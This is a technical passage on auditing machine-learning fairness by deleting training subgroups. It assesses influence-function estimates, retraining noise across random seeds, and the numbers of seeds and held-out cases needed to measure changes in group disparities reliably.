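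An auditor already has the row scores, so checking their variance takes little extra computation. But the evidence for this check is indirect. Choi and colleagues used random groups and the loss on single test cases, and they compared their estimates with a reference that penalizes changes in the model's outputs and parameters, not with ordinary retraining. They also note that the variance alone doesn't limit how large the error can be.

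### Neural networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports preliminary tests on groups. For a small network trained on flower measurements, the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was low at every group size, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on handwritten digits and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ranking subgroups by estimates this poor would be little better than ranking them at random.

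In the paper's more extensive tests on single rows, the accuracy of the estimates varied widely with the network. For a small network trained on the flower data, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when there was a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. Deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, which makes a straight-line estimate reliable over a shorter distance.

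Shrinking the subgroup doesn't remove all of the error, because some of it doesn't come from distance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes for a neural network's Hessian change what the formula estimates, so its target is no longer the effect of retraining.

Heo and colleagues tested groups that were a small share of the data but consisted of very similar rows. They used six combinations of data and model, from a logistic regression on handwritten digits to a nine-layer network on photographs. Two of the six predicted numbers instead of classes. To build a group, they picked a training row at random and added the rows for which the model's output was most similar. Each group had 400 rows, or 100 for a small dataset about concrete. They built 50 groups for each combination, retrained the model from scratch without each group, and measured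 the change in average loss on held-out cases.

The first-order estimate's rank correlation was strong on the handwritten digits and close to zero on the harder combinations. The standard digit dataset has 60,000 training images and the photograph dataset has 50,000, so 400 rows are less than 1% of either. A low support therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate for a neural network.

Adding Heo and colleagues' interaction term, which accounts for overlap in the effects of similar rows, raised the rank correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. The parameter correction that Gopher uses was unstable in the same tests. Adding it to the interaction term either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. That correction was designed for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, and has performed better on them.

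### Gopher's tests on disparities

Few of these comparisons measure the effect on fairness, which is what a fairness auditor wants to know. But Pradhan and colleagues compared Gopher's estimates with retraining for three fairness measures on the 1,000-row German credit data. They tested a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with one layer of ten units.

Gopher's corrected estimate was closer to the retrained disparity than the plain first-order sum or a single step of gradient descent was. It was close mainly when the deletion didn't change the model's parameters much. All the methods had larger errors for groups with large effects, which were usually the larger groups. The experiment measured absolute errors, which show how far off an estimated contribution might be but not whether the estimates rank the subgroups correctly.

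On the Adult census data, the corrected estimate greatly underestimated the effects of deletion for the small neural network. Pradhan and colleagues used retraining to report the actual effect of each of Gopher's top three subgroups:

| Gopher's rank | Support | Contribution after retraining | Contribution divided by support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89% | 0.120 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.27% | 0.110 | 1.8 |
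| 3 | 7.39% | 0.060 | 0.8 |

The retrained results would have put the second subgroup first. Pradhan and colleagues also mention that deleting all married people, about 47% of the rows, removes almost all of the bias. They say this subgroup isn't among the top explanations because its score, contribution divided by support, is low. But a contribution close to 1 with a support of 0.47 gives a score of about 2.1, higher than all three scores in the table. Even a contribution of 0.9 would give 1.9.

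If the remark about married people refers to the same network, Gopher probably ranked their rule low because it underestimated the effect of deleting such a large subgroup. Its score already divides by support, so underestimating the effect more for larger subgroups penalizes them a second time. That rule is also the one that matches the known fault in the data, which is that household income was recorded for married people.

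More recent methods also apply influence functions to fairness. *IFFair (2025)* adds up a row's estimated effects on everyone in each demographic group and uses the totals to reweight the training data. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning (2025)* estimates how removing a row would change demographic parity on the test set, and a negative value suggests that removal would make the model fairer. Both methods score single rows, where the first-order formula is most accurate. If an auditor adds up these scores over a subgroup with 15% of the data, the total has all the errors of the first-order sum.

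### FUME's test and what "exact" promises

Surve and Pradhan's 2025 check on FUME does use fairness measures as the target, namely statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. For each of 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 subsets described by rules, all from the German credit data, they compared the contribution after unlearning with the contribution after retraining. The subsets had up to 5% of the rows, 5% to 15%, or at least 30%.

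They plot one of these nine combinations, predictive parity at 5% to 15%, and report similar results for the rest. Most points in the plot lie on or near the line of perfect agreement. Elsewhere, they say that the estimates are correct for subsets with up to 5% of the rows but differ by up to 25% for subsets with 5% to 15%. This must be a relative difference, because the contributions in the plot run only from about 0.08 to 0.20. The estimate for an actual contribution of 0.16 could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.20.

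Differences of up to 25% are surprising for a method that Surve and Pradhan call exact. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* proves that deletion and retraining produce the same distribution of forests, not that they produce the same individual forest, although its abstract claims "exactly the same model as retraining from scratch".

Suppose that after a certain deletion, retraining the lender's forest gives 71, 72 or 73 approvals in the protected group with equal probability, and always 138 in the comparison group. The gap is then 0.131, 0.125 or 0.119, and the contribution is 0.34, 0.375 or 0.41. Exact unlearning gives the same results with the same probabilities. One unlearned forest and one retrained forest will therefore agree only a third of the time, and two ninths of the time one will give 0.34 and the other 0.41. Neither is the true answer, since both are draws from the same distribution.

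Exact unlearning can still produce scatter around the line of perfect agreement. A fairer test would repeat both procedures many times for each subset and compare their averages. If the averages differed, something would be wrong with the unlearning.

The guarantee of equal probabilities holds however many rows are deleted, so it doesn't explain why the differences are larger for larger subsets. One possibility is that a small deletion changes few of the forest's splits, so if the retrained forest starts from the same random seed, both forests stay close to the original. A large deletion would cause their random choices to diverge. Another possibility is an error in FUME's version of the unlearning procedure, which updates each node once for a whole subset. Surve and Pradhan rely on the guarantee for DaRE, whose procedure deletes one row at a time.

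The differences are large enough to matter for FUME's rankings. The five leading subgroups in the German data have contributions between 0.90 and 0.98 for statistical parity, so errors of 10% could put them in any order or replace some with other subgroups.

### Shares of the data and numbers of rows

A support of 5% means 50 rows in a dataset of 1,000 and about 7,000 rows in the California census income data. A given share has the same effect on the average in both, but 50 rows represent the people in the subgroup much less precisely, so a few unusual borrowers can determine the apparent effect of deleting the subgroup.

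FUME's statistical parity results for subgroups with 5% to 15% of the rows look quite different in small and large datasets. The second column in the table counts 5% of all the rows, so 5% of the training rows is a somewhat smaller number.

| Data | Rows in a 5% subgroup | Largest contribution | Fifth-largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| MEPS | 554 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
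| Adult | 2,261 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| New York stop-and-frisk | 3,627 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| California census income | 6,992 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The fifth-largest contribution falls steadily as the number of rows grows. Surve and Pradhan conclude that auditors need to look for larger subgroups in larger datasets, because a subgroup with 5% to 15% of the rows is unlikely to account for much of the bias when there are more than 100,000 rows. The stop-and-frisk data, with 72,546 rows, are a clear exception. Deleting the women, who make up 6.51% of the rows, removed the whole racial gap in the forest's predictions.

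Size may matter in ways other than the one Surve and Pradhan suggest. In a large dataset, many other rows can carry the same pattern as the deleted ones, so the forest learns it anyway. In a small dataset, chance has more effect on the results, and a search that reports the best of many subgroups will tend to pick those whose estimates are high by chance. An auditor with only 1,000 rows should therefore be suspicious of a contribution of 0.98 from 50 of them.

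Surve and Pradhan also searched for subgroups in other ranges of support. On the German data, deleting the leading subgroups removed a large part of the gap in all three ranges. On the California data, deleting the best subgroup with 5% to 15% of the rows removed 27% of the gap, while deleting subgroups with more than 30% of the rows removed around 70%.

The larger subgroups in the California data contain at least 42,000 people, but per row they are not much more responsible for the gap than the smaller ones. The best subgroup in the lower support range has 14.74% of the rows, and its contribution is 1.9 times its support. For a subgroup with more than 30% of the rows and a contribution of 0.7, the ratio of contribution to support is below 2.4. In the German data, the top subgroup's contribution is almost 20 times its support. The disparity in the California forest seems to depend on patterns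 spread through much of the data, and no small subgroup that FUME found accounts for most of it.

The random-deletion control at the same size would show how much of the 70% comes merely from training on less data.

### Very small and very large subgroups

First-order estimates are most accurate for small subgroups, but the effects of small subgroups are the hardest to confirm. Deleting ten of the lender's 1,000 rows may change one decision or none. One more approval in the protected group lowers the gap by 0.00625, a contribution of 0.03, and the random choices in training can easily change a decision or two by themselves. Basu and colleagues had the same problem with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images. They suggested measuring the effects of groups because the effect of removing one image was too small to measure reliably.

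If the auditor fully trains a logistic regression with no random choices, the estimate for a small subgroup can be more informative than the approval gap after retraining. The smoothed gap reflects shifts in probability that are too small to change any decision, though such shifts may have no practical importance.

Large subgroups have large effects, which retraining can usually detect. But the estimates fail for these subgroups, and even the retrained result is hard to interpret. A model retrained without 47% of the rows describes a rather different population and may be less accurate. In FUME's experiments, accuracy fell by at most about 4% when subgroups had 5% to 15% of the rows, but deleting several times as many rows removes much more of what the model could learn. A rule that covers almost half the table also does little to help an investigator decide which records to check.

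Estimates can rank subgroups correctly even when their magnitudes are wrong. For example, the order would stay the same if every estimate were 30% too low. Errors that grow with subgroup size can also preserve the order, as long as the actual effects differ by more than the errors do. Koh and colleagues' largest groups had 100 times as many rows as their smallest. On average, the correction for size varies only from 1.00 to 1.33 over that range, while the effects of equally unusual groups vary more than a hundredfold. Some of the high rank correlations may therefore arise because deleting more rows usually has a larger effect, and an auditor who compares subgroups of similar size has a harder task.

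The subgroups are most likely to be ranked in the wrong order when their estimates are close and their supports are far apart. Suppose the estimated contributions are 0.36 for a subgroup with 5% of the rows and 0.33 for one with 25%. If their errors match the averages, the actual contributions are 0.38 and 0.44, and the larger subgroup should rank first. Under that assumption, for supports between 5% and 25%, one estimate must be at least 27% higher than another to guarantee that its subgroup contributes more. An auditor who uses estimates to choose which subgroups to retrain for should therefore set a lower cut-off for larger subgroups.

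## How much does the result change when training is repeated?

For many models, retraining gives a different disparity each time, even if the auditor deletes nothing. An auditor who trains once with a subgroup and once without it can mistake this retraining noise for the subgroup's effect. The noise also affects any check of an estimate that uses the retrained disparity as the right answer.

### Where the variation comes from

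A neural network starts from random weights, and the training program usually shuffles the rows before each pass through the data. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. A random forest uses randomly chosen features or thresholds to build its trees. All these choices depend on the random seed, so changing the seed changes the model. A logistic regression trained to the minimum of its loss doesn't vary this way, because the loss has only one minimum.

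Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. They trained a small network 50 times in each setting and tracked the average of its gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women. On a census income task, the gaps of runs with the same data order but different initial weights rose and fell together across epochs, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent updates had the most effect. When networks with different training histories were trained further on the same sequence of rows, their gaps converged.

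The instability was worst for the smallest group, women with high incomes. The share of these women whose prediction changed at least once after the hundredth epoch was almost twice the share in any other group. The true positive rate for women is calculated only from their predictions. The network's overall performance varied much less, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation between training runs of a deep network. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained each of 27 systems 16 times with the same seed, data and hardware. The runs still differed because of parallel computation and rounding. In the worst case, the gap between men and women in a classifier of celebrity photographs ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. A different system scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, which fall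 on either side of a 20% limit that has figured in a US legal case. But the range was under 0.1 percentage points for an image-labelling system whose gap was averaged over many labels.

Rounding seems to matter much less once training is over. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a trained language model fixed and changed only the precision of its arithmetic. Switching to a common, faster setting changed about 40 of 204,204 decisions and none of the verdicts in their main planned fairness tests.

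### How far fairness results have moved

Early evidence came from changing the split between training and held-out data. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran a range of algorithms on ten random splits and reported "surprising variability" in the fairness measures. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a similar test with ten random splits of the Adult data, in which fairness generally varied little. Neither test isolates retraining noise, because a new split also changes the training rows and the held-out people. A deletion audit uses the same split for both classifiers, so the split can't create a false difference between them, but the subgroup's contribution might be different with another split.

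Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argued that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets comes from examining one model at a time. For each of ten splits, they resampled the training rows 101 times and trained a model on each sample. On the COMPAS data, their logistic regressions (not the commercial tool that ProPublica investigated) had average false positive rates of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.8. The Adult data were an exception, because the gap between men's and women's false negative rates for random forests was 6.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.3.

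Cooper and colleagues' models differ in their training rows as well as their random choices, so the figures overstate the noise from retraining alone. Still, an auditor who trained one model on the COMPAS data and found a five-point gap might look for a subgroup that caused it when much of the gap came from chance. An auditor of the Adult model would have a stable disparity to explain.

More recent work finds large seed effects in much bigger models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model with different seeds and levels of audio compression. In a grid of three of each, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for around 90%.

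Six training runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical error rates on recordings like those in the training data. But their error rates for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by up to 4.68 points. That range is 2.7 times as wide as the interval Ginjala and colleagues got by resampling the test recordings for one run, which reflects only sampling error. Training on 960 hours of speech instead of 460 reduced the seed's effect but didn't remove it.

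### Using the same seeds with and without the subgroup

Suppose the lender's classifier is a small neural network. Over many random seeds, its approval gap averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about five approvals in the protected group. When the classifier is trained without the 5% subgroup from the earlier example, the gap averages 0.125 with the same standard deviation.

If the auditor trains once on each version of the data with unrelated seeds, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03 = 0.042. Ginjala and colleagues treat a difference between two single runs as more than seed noise only if it exceeds 2.77 (1.96 × √2) standard deviations of one run, which is 0.083 for the lender. The subgroup's effect of 0.075 would fail this test, even though deleting the subgroup removes over a third of the gap.

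Training both versions with the same seed cancels some of the noise. If σ is the standard deviation of each gap and r is the correlation between the two gaps across seeds, the standard deviation of the effect is:

σ √(2(1 − r))

If r is 0, pairing the runs leaves the standard deviation of the lender's effect at 0.042. The standard deviation falls to 0.03 if r is 0.5 and to 0.013 if r is 0.9.

Reusing the seed number doesn't guarantee a high correlation. A program that shuffles 950 rows will generally put them in a different order than if it had shuffled all 1,000, and order matters most in Ganesh and colleagues' results. Shuffling the full data and then skipping the deleted rows keeps the remaining rows in the same order. For a forest, giving each tree its own seed prevents a change in one tree from altering the random choices in the next.

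Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used paired training runs to test a method that estimates how training passages influence a language model. They trained a small model, GPT-2, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They repeated this with 50 seeds, making 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. For a given seed, every run had the same initial weights, the same passage order in each epoch and the same division into batches of eight. Omitting a passage left its batch with seven and the other batches unchanged. They also switched off dropout and used deterministic algorithms.

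The measured effect of each passage was its average over the 50 seeds. LoRIF's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with these effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. For larger deletions, from 128 passages to a quarter of a corpus of 232,585, Li and colleagues used only three paired seeds.

They also point out that a model trained for a fixed number of epochs receives fewer updates when it has less data. If the lender deletes 20% of the rows, the network gets about 20% fewer updates, and the gap may change just because the network trained for less time. The random-deletion control has the same number of updates as the real deletion, so comparing the two removes this effect.

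### How many seeds an audit needs

Averaging the effect over n paired seeds divides its standard deviation by √n, which gives the standard error of the average. A common standard for telling an effect from zero is that it should be at least two standard errors away. Suppose the effect varies by 0.03 from seed to seed and the auditor wants to detect a fall of 0.015 in the gap, a contribution of 0.075. The number of paired seeds is:

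n = (2 × 0.03 / 0.015)² = 16

This takes at least 32 training runs. If the true effect is exactly 0.015, the measured average will be less than two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the 2 in the formula becomes 2.8 and the auditor needs 32 paired seeds, or 64 runs.

| True fall in the gap | Contribution | Paired seeds for two standard errors | Paired seeds for an 80% chance of detection |
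|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.015 | 0.075 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.00625 | 0.03 | 93 | 181 |

The numbers in the top row are a little too low, because an auditor with so few seeds also has to estimate the 0.03 from those same seeds. About ten seeds would be safer than eight.

The number of seeds needed quadruples if the effect is half as large or the noise is twice as large. A pilot of six seeds gives an auditor only a rough estimate of the noise. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so a calculated requirement of 16 seeds might really be between 6 and 96. Ginjala and colleagues similarly warn that their own table of seed requirements, also based on six runs, is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

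To measure the noise in neural networks with less compute, Ganesh and colleagues suggest calculating the disparity after each epoch of one long run. In their tests, the disparities over epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final disparities of 200 separate runs. This method gives the spread of the disparity but not the correlation between paired runs, so the auditor still needs to train some pairs.

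The same full-data runs can serve as the baseline for every subgroup, so testing 100 subgroups with 16 seeds takes 16 × 101 = 1,616 runs, or about four and a half hours at ten seconds each.

### Why a few dozen rows are often too few

If a subgroup of 30 rows in a table of 1,000 contributes in proportion to its size, its contribution is 0.03, or about one approval in the lender's protected group. The auditor would need roughly 100 to 200 paired seeds to detect it. An effect of 0.015 would require a contribution 2.5 times the subgroup's share of the rows.

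Some subgroups may do this, as FUME's best subgroup in the German data did, but the three Adult subgroups that Pradhan and colleagues checked by retraining did not.

In a large table, detecting the effect of a small subgroup can take an impractical number of seeds. A subgroup of 36 rows among 45,000 has a support of 0.08%. If its contribution is 1.8 times its support, the highest ratio among those three Adult subgroups, deleting it lowers a gap of 0.20 by about 0.0003, and the auditor would need more than 43,000 paired seeds. If the noise were ten times smaller, the auditor would still need over 400. Such a subgroup may have a real effect, but the auditor can't establish it by retraining, and it would be too small to matter to the lender.

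### Averages and distributions

When averaging contributions across runs, the auditor should divide the average fall in the gap by the average original gap. Averaging each run's contribution instead can be misleading when some runs have a small gap. Suppose another lender's gap is 0.01 with one seed and 0.07 with a second, and a deletion lowers both by 0.01. The contributions are 1 and 0.14, which average 0.57, while the average fall divided by the average gap is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

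The average gap describes the training recipe, but the lender uses one classifier. If the recipe gives an average gap of 0.20 and the lender's classifier has a gap of 0.23, the extra 0.03 came from the seed, not from any subgroup. The lender might remove it by training again on the same data.

Deleting a subgroup can also change the spread of results without changing their average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data change the whole distribution of a model's outputs over training runs. It identifies training examples that alter this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose deleting a subgroup leaves the lender's average gap at 0.20 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.01. The average effect is zero, but about one run in 20 had a gap above 0.25 before the deletion,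 and almost none would afterwards.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) gives another reason why a mean isn't enough. Deleting one training example raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effects are the same. Someone who plans to retrain once would do better to delete the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best would prefer to delete the second.

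*Attributing Model Unfairness to Training Subgroups by Deleting Them* defines a subgroup's influence through a hypothesis test. An investigator sees one trained classifier's gap and has to decide whether the subgroup was in its training data. The investigator can report a deletion that didn't happen or miss one that did, and the easier it is to avoid both errors, the more influential the subgroup. If the gaps with and without the subgroup have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the trade-off between the errors depends only on μ, the difference between the two average gaps divided by that standard deviation.

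For the lender's 5% subgroup, μ is 0.075/0.03 = 2.5. A test that wrongly reports a deletion 5% of the time would miss about 20% of real deletions. For an effect of 0.015, μ is 0.5 and the same test would miss 87%.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from the updates within one training run. At each update, they calculate how much a batch with the subgroup and a batch without it would each lower the loss on a test case. They compare the two sets of results and scale the difference up to the whole run. If one update has an influence of μ, then k updates have an influence of at most √k·μ. They also prove that the test approaches the Gaussian case as the number of similar updates grows, much as sums of random numbers do.

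In a test on handwritten digits, swapping the order of two training images greatly changed the score that older influence methods gave one of them. Scores from f-INE were much more consistent across seeds. However, an auditor would have to replace the loss with a smoothed disparity, and f-INE's estimate uses a linear approximation at each update. The method also doesn't apply to random forests, because they don't learn through a long series of similar updates.

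### Noise in the tests of estimates

Retraining noise also makes estimation methods look worse than they are. Researchers often test such methods by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the results with the predictions. Noise in the retrained results pulls the correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate the size of this effect:

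measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For an image classifier, the variance due to the training seed was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For two language models, the typical ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. For the image classifier, a method with a true correlation of 0.60 would score 0.29 with one seed per subset and 0.46 with five.

Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging over more seeds. They train on each subset with as few as two seeds, estimate the noise variance from the differences between seeds, and subtract its contribution from the variance of the results. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with the same accuracy and two to five times fewer retrainings. The saving applies when testing a method over many subsets, but confirming the effect of one particular subgroup still takes as many seeds as before.

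An auditor with many candidate subgroups can use the same subtraction to estimate how much the true effects vary. Suppose the lender tests 100 subgroups with two paired seeds each, and their average effects have a standard deviation of 0.025. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, noise accounts for 0.03²/2 = 0.00045 of the total variance of 0.025² = 0.000625. That leaves 0.000175, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Almost three quarters of the variance between the measured effects is noise, which has probably inflated the largest one. Repeating the test on the leading subgroups with new seeds would give estimates without this inflation.

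## How many held-out cases does the audit need?

Training with many seeds averages out retraining noise, but the lender would still measure every gap on the same 400 held-out applicants. A different 400 would give different gaps even with the same classifier, a variation called sampling error. The lender measured an approval gap of 0.20, but the gap among everyone who might apply could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30.

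### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a classifier would approve a share r of all the people in a group. In a random sample of n members, the approval rate varies around r with a variance of r(1 − r)/n, just as the share of heads varies in n tosses of a biased coin. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and their variances add up. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the total:

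√[ r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ ]

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the protected and comparison groups. The formula uses the measured rates because the auditor doesn't know the true ones. For the lender's approval gap, it gives a standard error of √(0.0015 + 0.0010) = 0.05. In about 95% of samples, the measured gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which gives the range of 0.10 to 0.30.

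The same formula works for the other measures, using the counts in their denominators. The last column shows how many held-out applicants the lender would need for a standard error of 0.01, assuming the same mix of people and the same rates.

| Rate | People in the denominators | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 160 and 240 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 10,000 |
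| True positive rate | 80 and 144 | 0.175 | 0.058 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 13,500 |
| False positive rate | 80 and 96 | 0.0875 | 0.052 | −0.01 to 0.19 | 10,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 64 and 144 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 9,900 |

The false positive gap may not exist outside this sample. The lender's defence that an approval means the same thing in both groups is also weaker than it looked, because the true gap in predictive value could be nearly 0.10 in either direction.

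The product r(1 − r) is largest, at 0.25, when r is one half. With n people in each group and rates near one half, the standard error is √(0.5/n), so getting it down to 0.01 takes 5,000 people in each group. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many people. Rates closer to 0 or 1 require fewer people. A standard error of 0.01 takes only 1,800 people in each group if both rates are near 0.9.

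*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which one group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group has the favourable label, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of measuring the gap of 0.05 to within 0.01, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled cases. The formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower rate. Most of the error comes from the smaller group's favourable cases, which are 4% of the total.

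An audit can be badly wrong with samples of the size auditors often have. Ji and colleagues repeatedly drew 50, 100 or 200 labelled cases from four standard fairness datasets. Many of the estimated gaps in true positive rate were two or three times the gap in the full test set, and a fairly large share had the opposite sign.

An auditor can instead choose the smallest gap that would matter and calculate the sample size needed to detect it, as DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. As with seeds, a gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. The lender therefore needs about 1,060 labelled applicants to detect a true positive gap of 0.10, and about 4,250 to detect a gap of 0.05.

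### Which measures lose the most cases

The number of people used to compute a group's true positive rate is the size of the held-out set times the group's share of it times the group's base rate. This number can be very small even when the share and the base rate are each only moderately small.

In Surve and Pradhan's version of the Adult census data, women are 32.5% of the rows, but high-earning women are only 3.7%. A held-out set of 9,000 would contain about 330 high-earning women. On that set, the standard error of the approval gap is 0.008 if the classifier's approval rates are close to the base rates. The standard error of the true positive gap is about 0.03, or three and a half times as large, if the true positive rates are near one half.

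The true positive rate is computed from the fewest cases when the favourable label is rare, as it is here. The false positive rate is computed from the fewest when nearly everyone has the favourable label, which is common in lending because most borrowers repay. Predictive parity is computed from few cases when the classifier approves few people, so a deletion that makes the classifier stricter will make this measure noisier.

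The approval gap doesn't depend on labels, so the lender can also measure it on every application it has on file, including those it turned down. With 10,000 applications in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.01. Measuring the gap for both the original and the retrained classifier would take very little computation.

### Why the change is easier to measure than the gap

A deletion audit mainly measures the change in the gap, and it tests both classifiers on the same 400 people. If the held-out set contains unusually strong comparison-group applicants, they will inflate the gap both before and after the deletion, so most of the error will cancel in the subtraction.

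Deleting the lender's 5% subgroup moved the approval gap from 0.20 to 0.125. Suppose that the individual decisions changed as follows:

| | Refusal became approval | Approval became refusal | Net change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (160) | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Comparison group (240) | 4 | 10 | −6 |

Give each person a score of 1 for a new approval, −1 for a new refusal and 0 for no change. The average score in a group is the change in its approval rate, which is 0.05 for the protected group and −0.025 for the comparison group. If c is the share of a group whose decision changed and m is its average score, the variance of that average is:

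(c − m²)/n

For the protected group, c is 16/160 = 0.10, so the variance is (0.10 − 0.0025)/160 = 0.00061. For the comparison group, c is 14/240 = 0.058, and the variance is 0.00024. The change in the gap is −0.075, with a standard error of √(0.00061 + 0.00024) = 0.029.

An auditor who overlooked the pairing would combine the standard errors of the two gaps, 0.050 and 0.051, as if they came from different people, and get 0.071. The 95% interval for the change would then run from −0.21 to 0.06, which includes zero, so the deletion might have done nothing. The paired interval runs from −0.13 to −0.02. Neither group's change is very clear on its own, since the rise in the protected group is 2.0 standard errors from zero and the fall in the comparison group is 1.6. The change in the gap is clearer, at 2.6 standard errors from zero.

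The advantage depends on how many decisions changed. The 370 people who got the same decision from both classifiers add nothing to c. Suppose instead that the retrained classifier had approved 40 protected applicants whom the original refused, and refused 32 whom the original approved. The net gain would still be eight and the gap would still fall by 0.075, but the standard error would be 0.055 and the fall could easily be due to chance. Unstable training reverses decisions in both directions like this, so using the same seed to train with and without the subgroup reduces sampling error as well as retraining noise.

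For small subgroups, the easiest approach is to count changed decisions. If the decisions for k people in one group change, all in the same direction, the change is roughly √k standard errors from zero, so k must be at least four to reach two standard errors. An exact test needs at least six, because it treats each changed decision as a coin toss, and five tosses all land on the same side one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% limit. A deletion that changes one or two decisions out of 400 can't be distinguished from no effect, even if the same decisions change with every seed.

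Sampling error and retraining noise also combine. If the effect varies by 0.03 from seed to seed, one pair of runs has a total error of about √(0.029² + 0.03²) = 0.042. Sixteen pairs cut the noise to 0.0075 and the total to 0.030. More seeds than that would be nearly useless to the lender, while four times as many applicants would halve the remaining error. (The sum is rough, because the seed-to-seed variation measured on 400 people already includes some sampling error.)

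### Absolute gaps are too large on average

The signed gap is right on average because samples that overstate it balance samples that understate it, but the absolute gap is too large on average. If two groups have the same true approval rate and the standard error is 0.05, the signed gap will be positive in half of the samples and negative in the other half, while the absolute gap will always be positive. The absolute gap will average about 0.04, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error.

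The exaggeration shrinks as the true gap grows. With the same standard error, a true gap of 0.05 gives an average absolute gap of 0.058, a true gap of 0.10 gives 0.101, and at a true gap of 0.20 the average and true gaps are practically equal.

Absolute gaps therefore understate the effect of the best deletions. If deleting a subgroup reduces the lender's true gap to zero, the absolute gap after retraining will still average 0.04, so FUME would measure an average contribution of 0.8 instead of 1. Taking absolute values also makes noisier measures look more unfair. In the Adult example above, a classifier with no true gap in either measure would show an average absolute gap of about 0.007 in approvals and 0.024 in true positive rates.

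The problem is worse with many groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) used simulations to test six measures of how much a rate varies across groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest groups and the average distance from the mean. All six were too high on average. With 5,000 people divided equally among the groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups, so a model would appear more unfair by language (say, 40 groups) than by age (say, 15) even if the true variation were the same.

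One of the six, the variance of the groups' rates, is easy to correct. On average, the observed variance is the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so the auditor can subtract an estimate of that mean. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 0.8 in every group, sampling error alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 0.057.

For two groups, the variance of the rates is half the squared gap, and the correction subtracts the squared standard error from the squared gap. The lender's approval gap falls only slightly, from 0.20 to √(0.20² − 0.05²) = 0.194. A measured gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes zero.

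Lum and colleagues found a problem with the bootstrap, the usual way of putting an interval around such a number. The bootstrap draws people from the held-out set with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. But each resample adds sampling error to rates that already contain it, so the error counts nearly twice. When all groups truly performed equally, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 simulations, even with the correction. After a second correction, for the error that resampling adds, over 99% of the intervals contained it. When the groups truly differed, the doubly corrected intervals contained the true variance 93% to 95% of the time.

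They also trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test set. The ordinary intervals indicated a definite disparity by both race and age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. An auditor who trusted the ordinary intervals might have searched for training rows to blame for a disparity that the data don't establish.

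### An interval for the contribution

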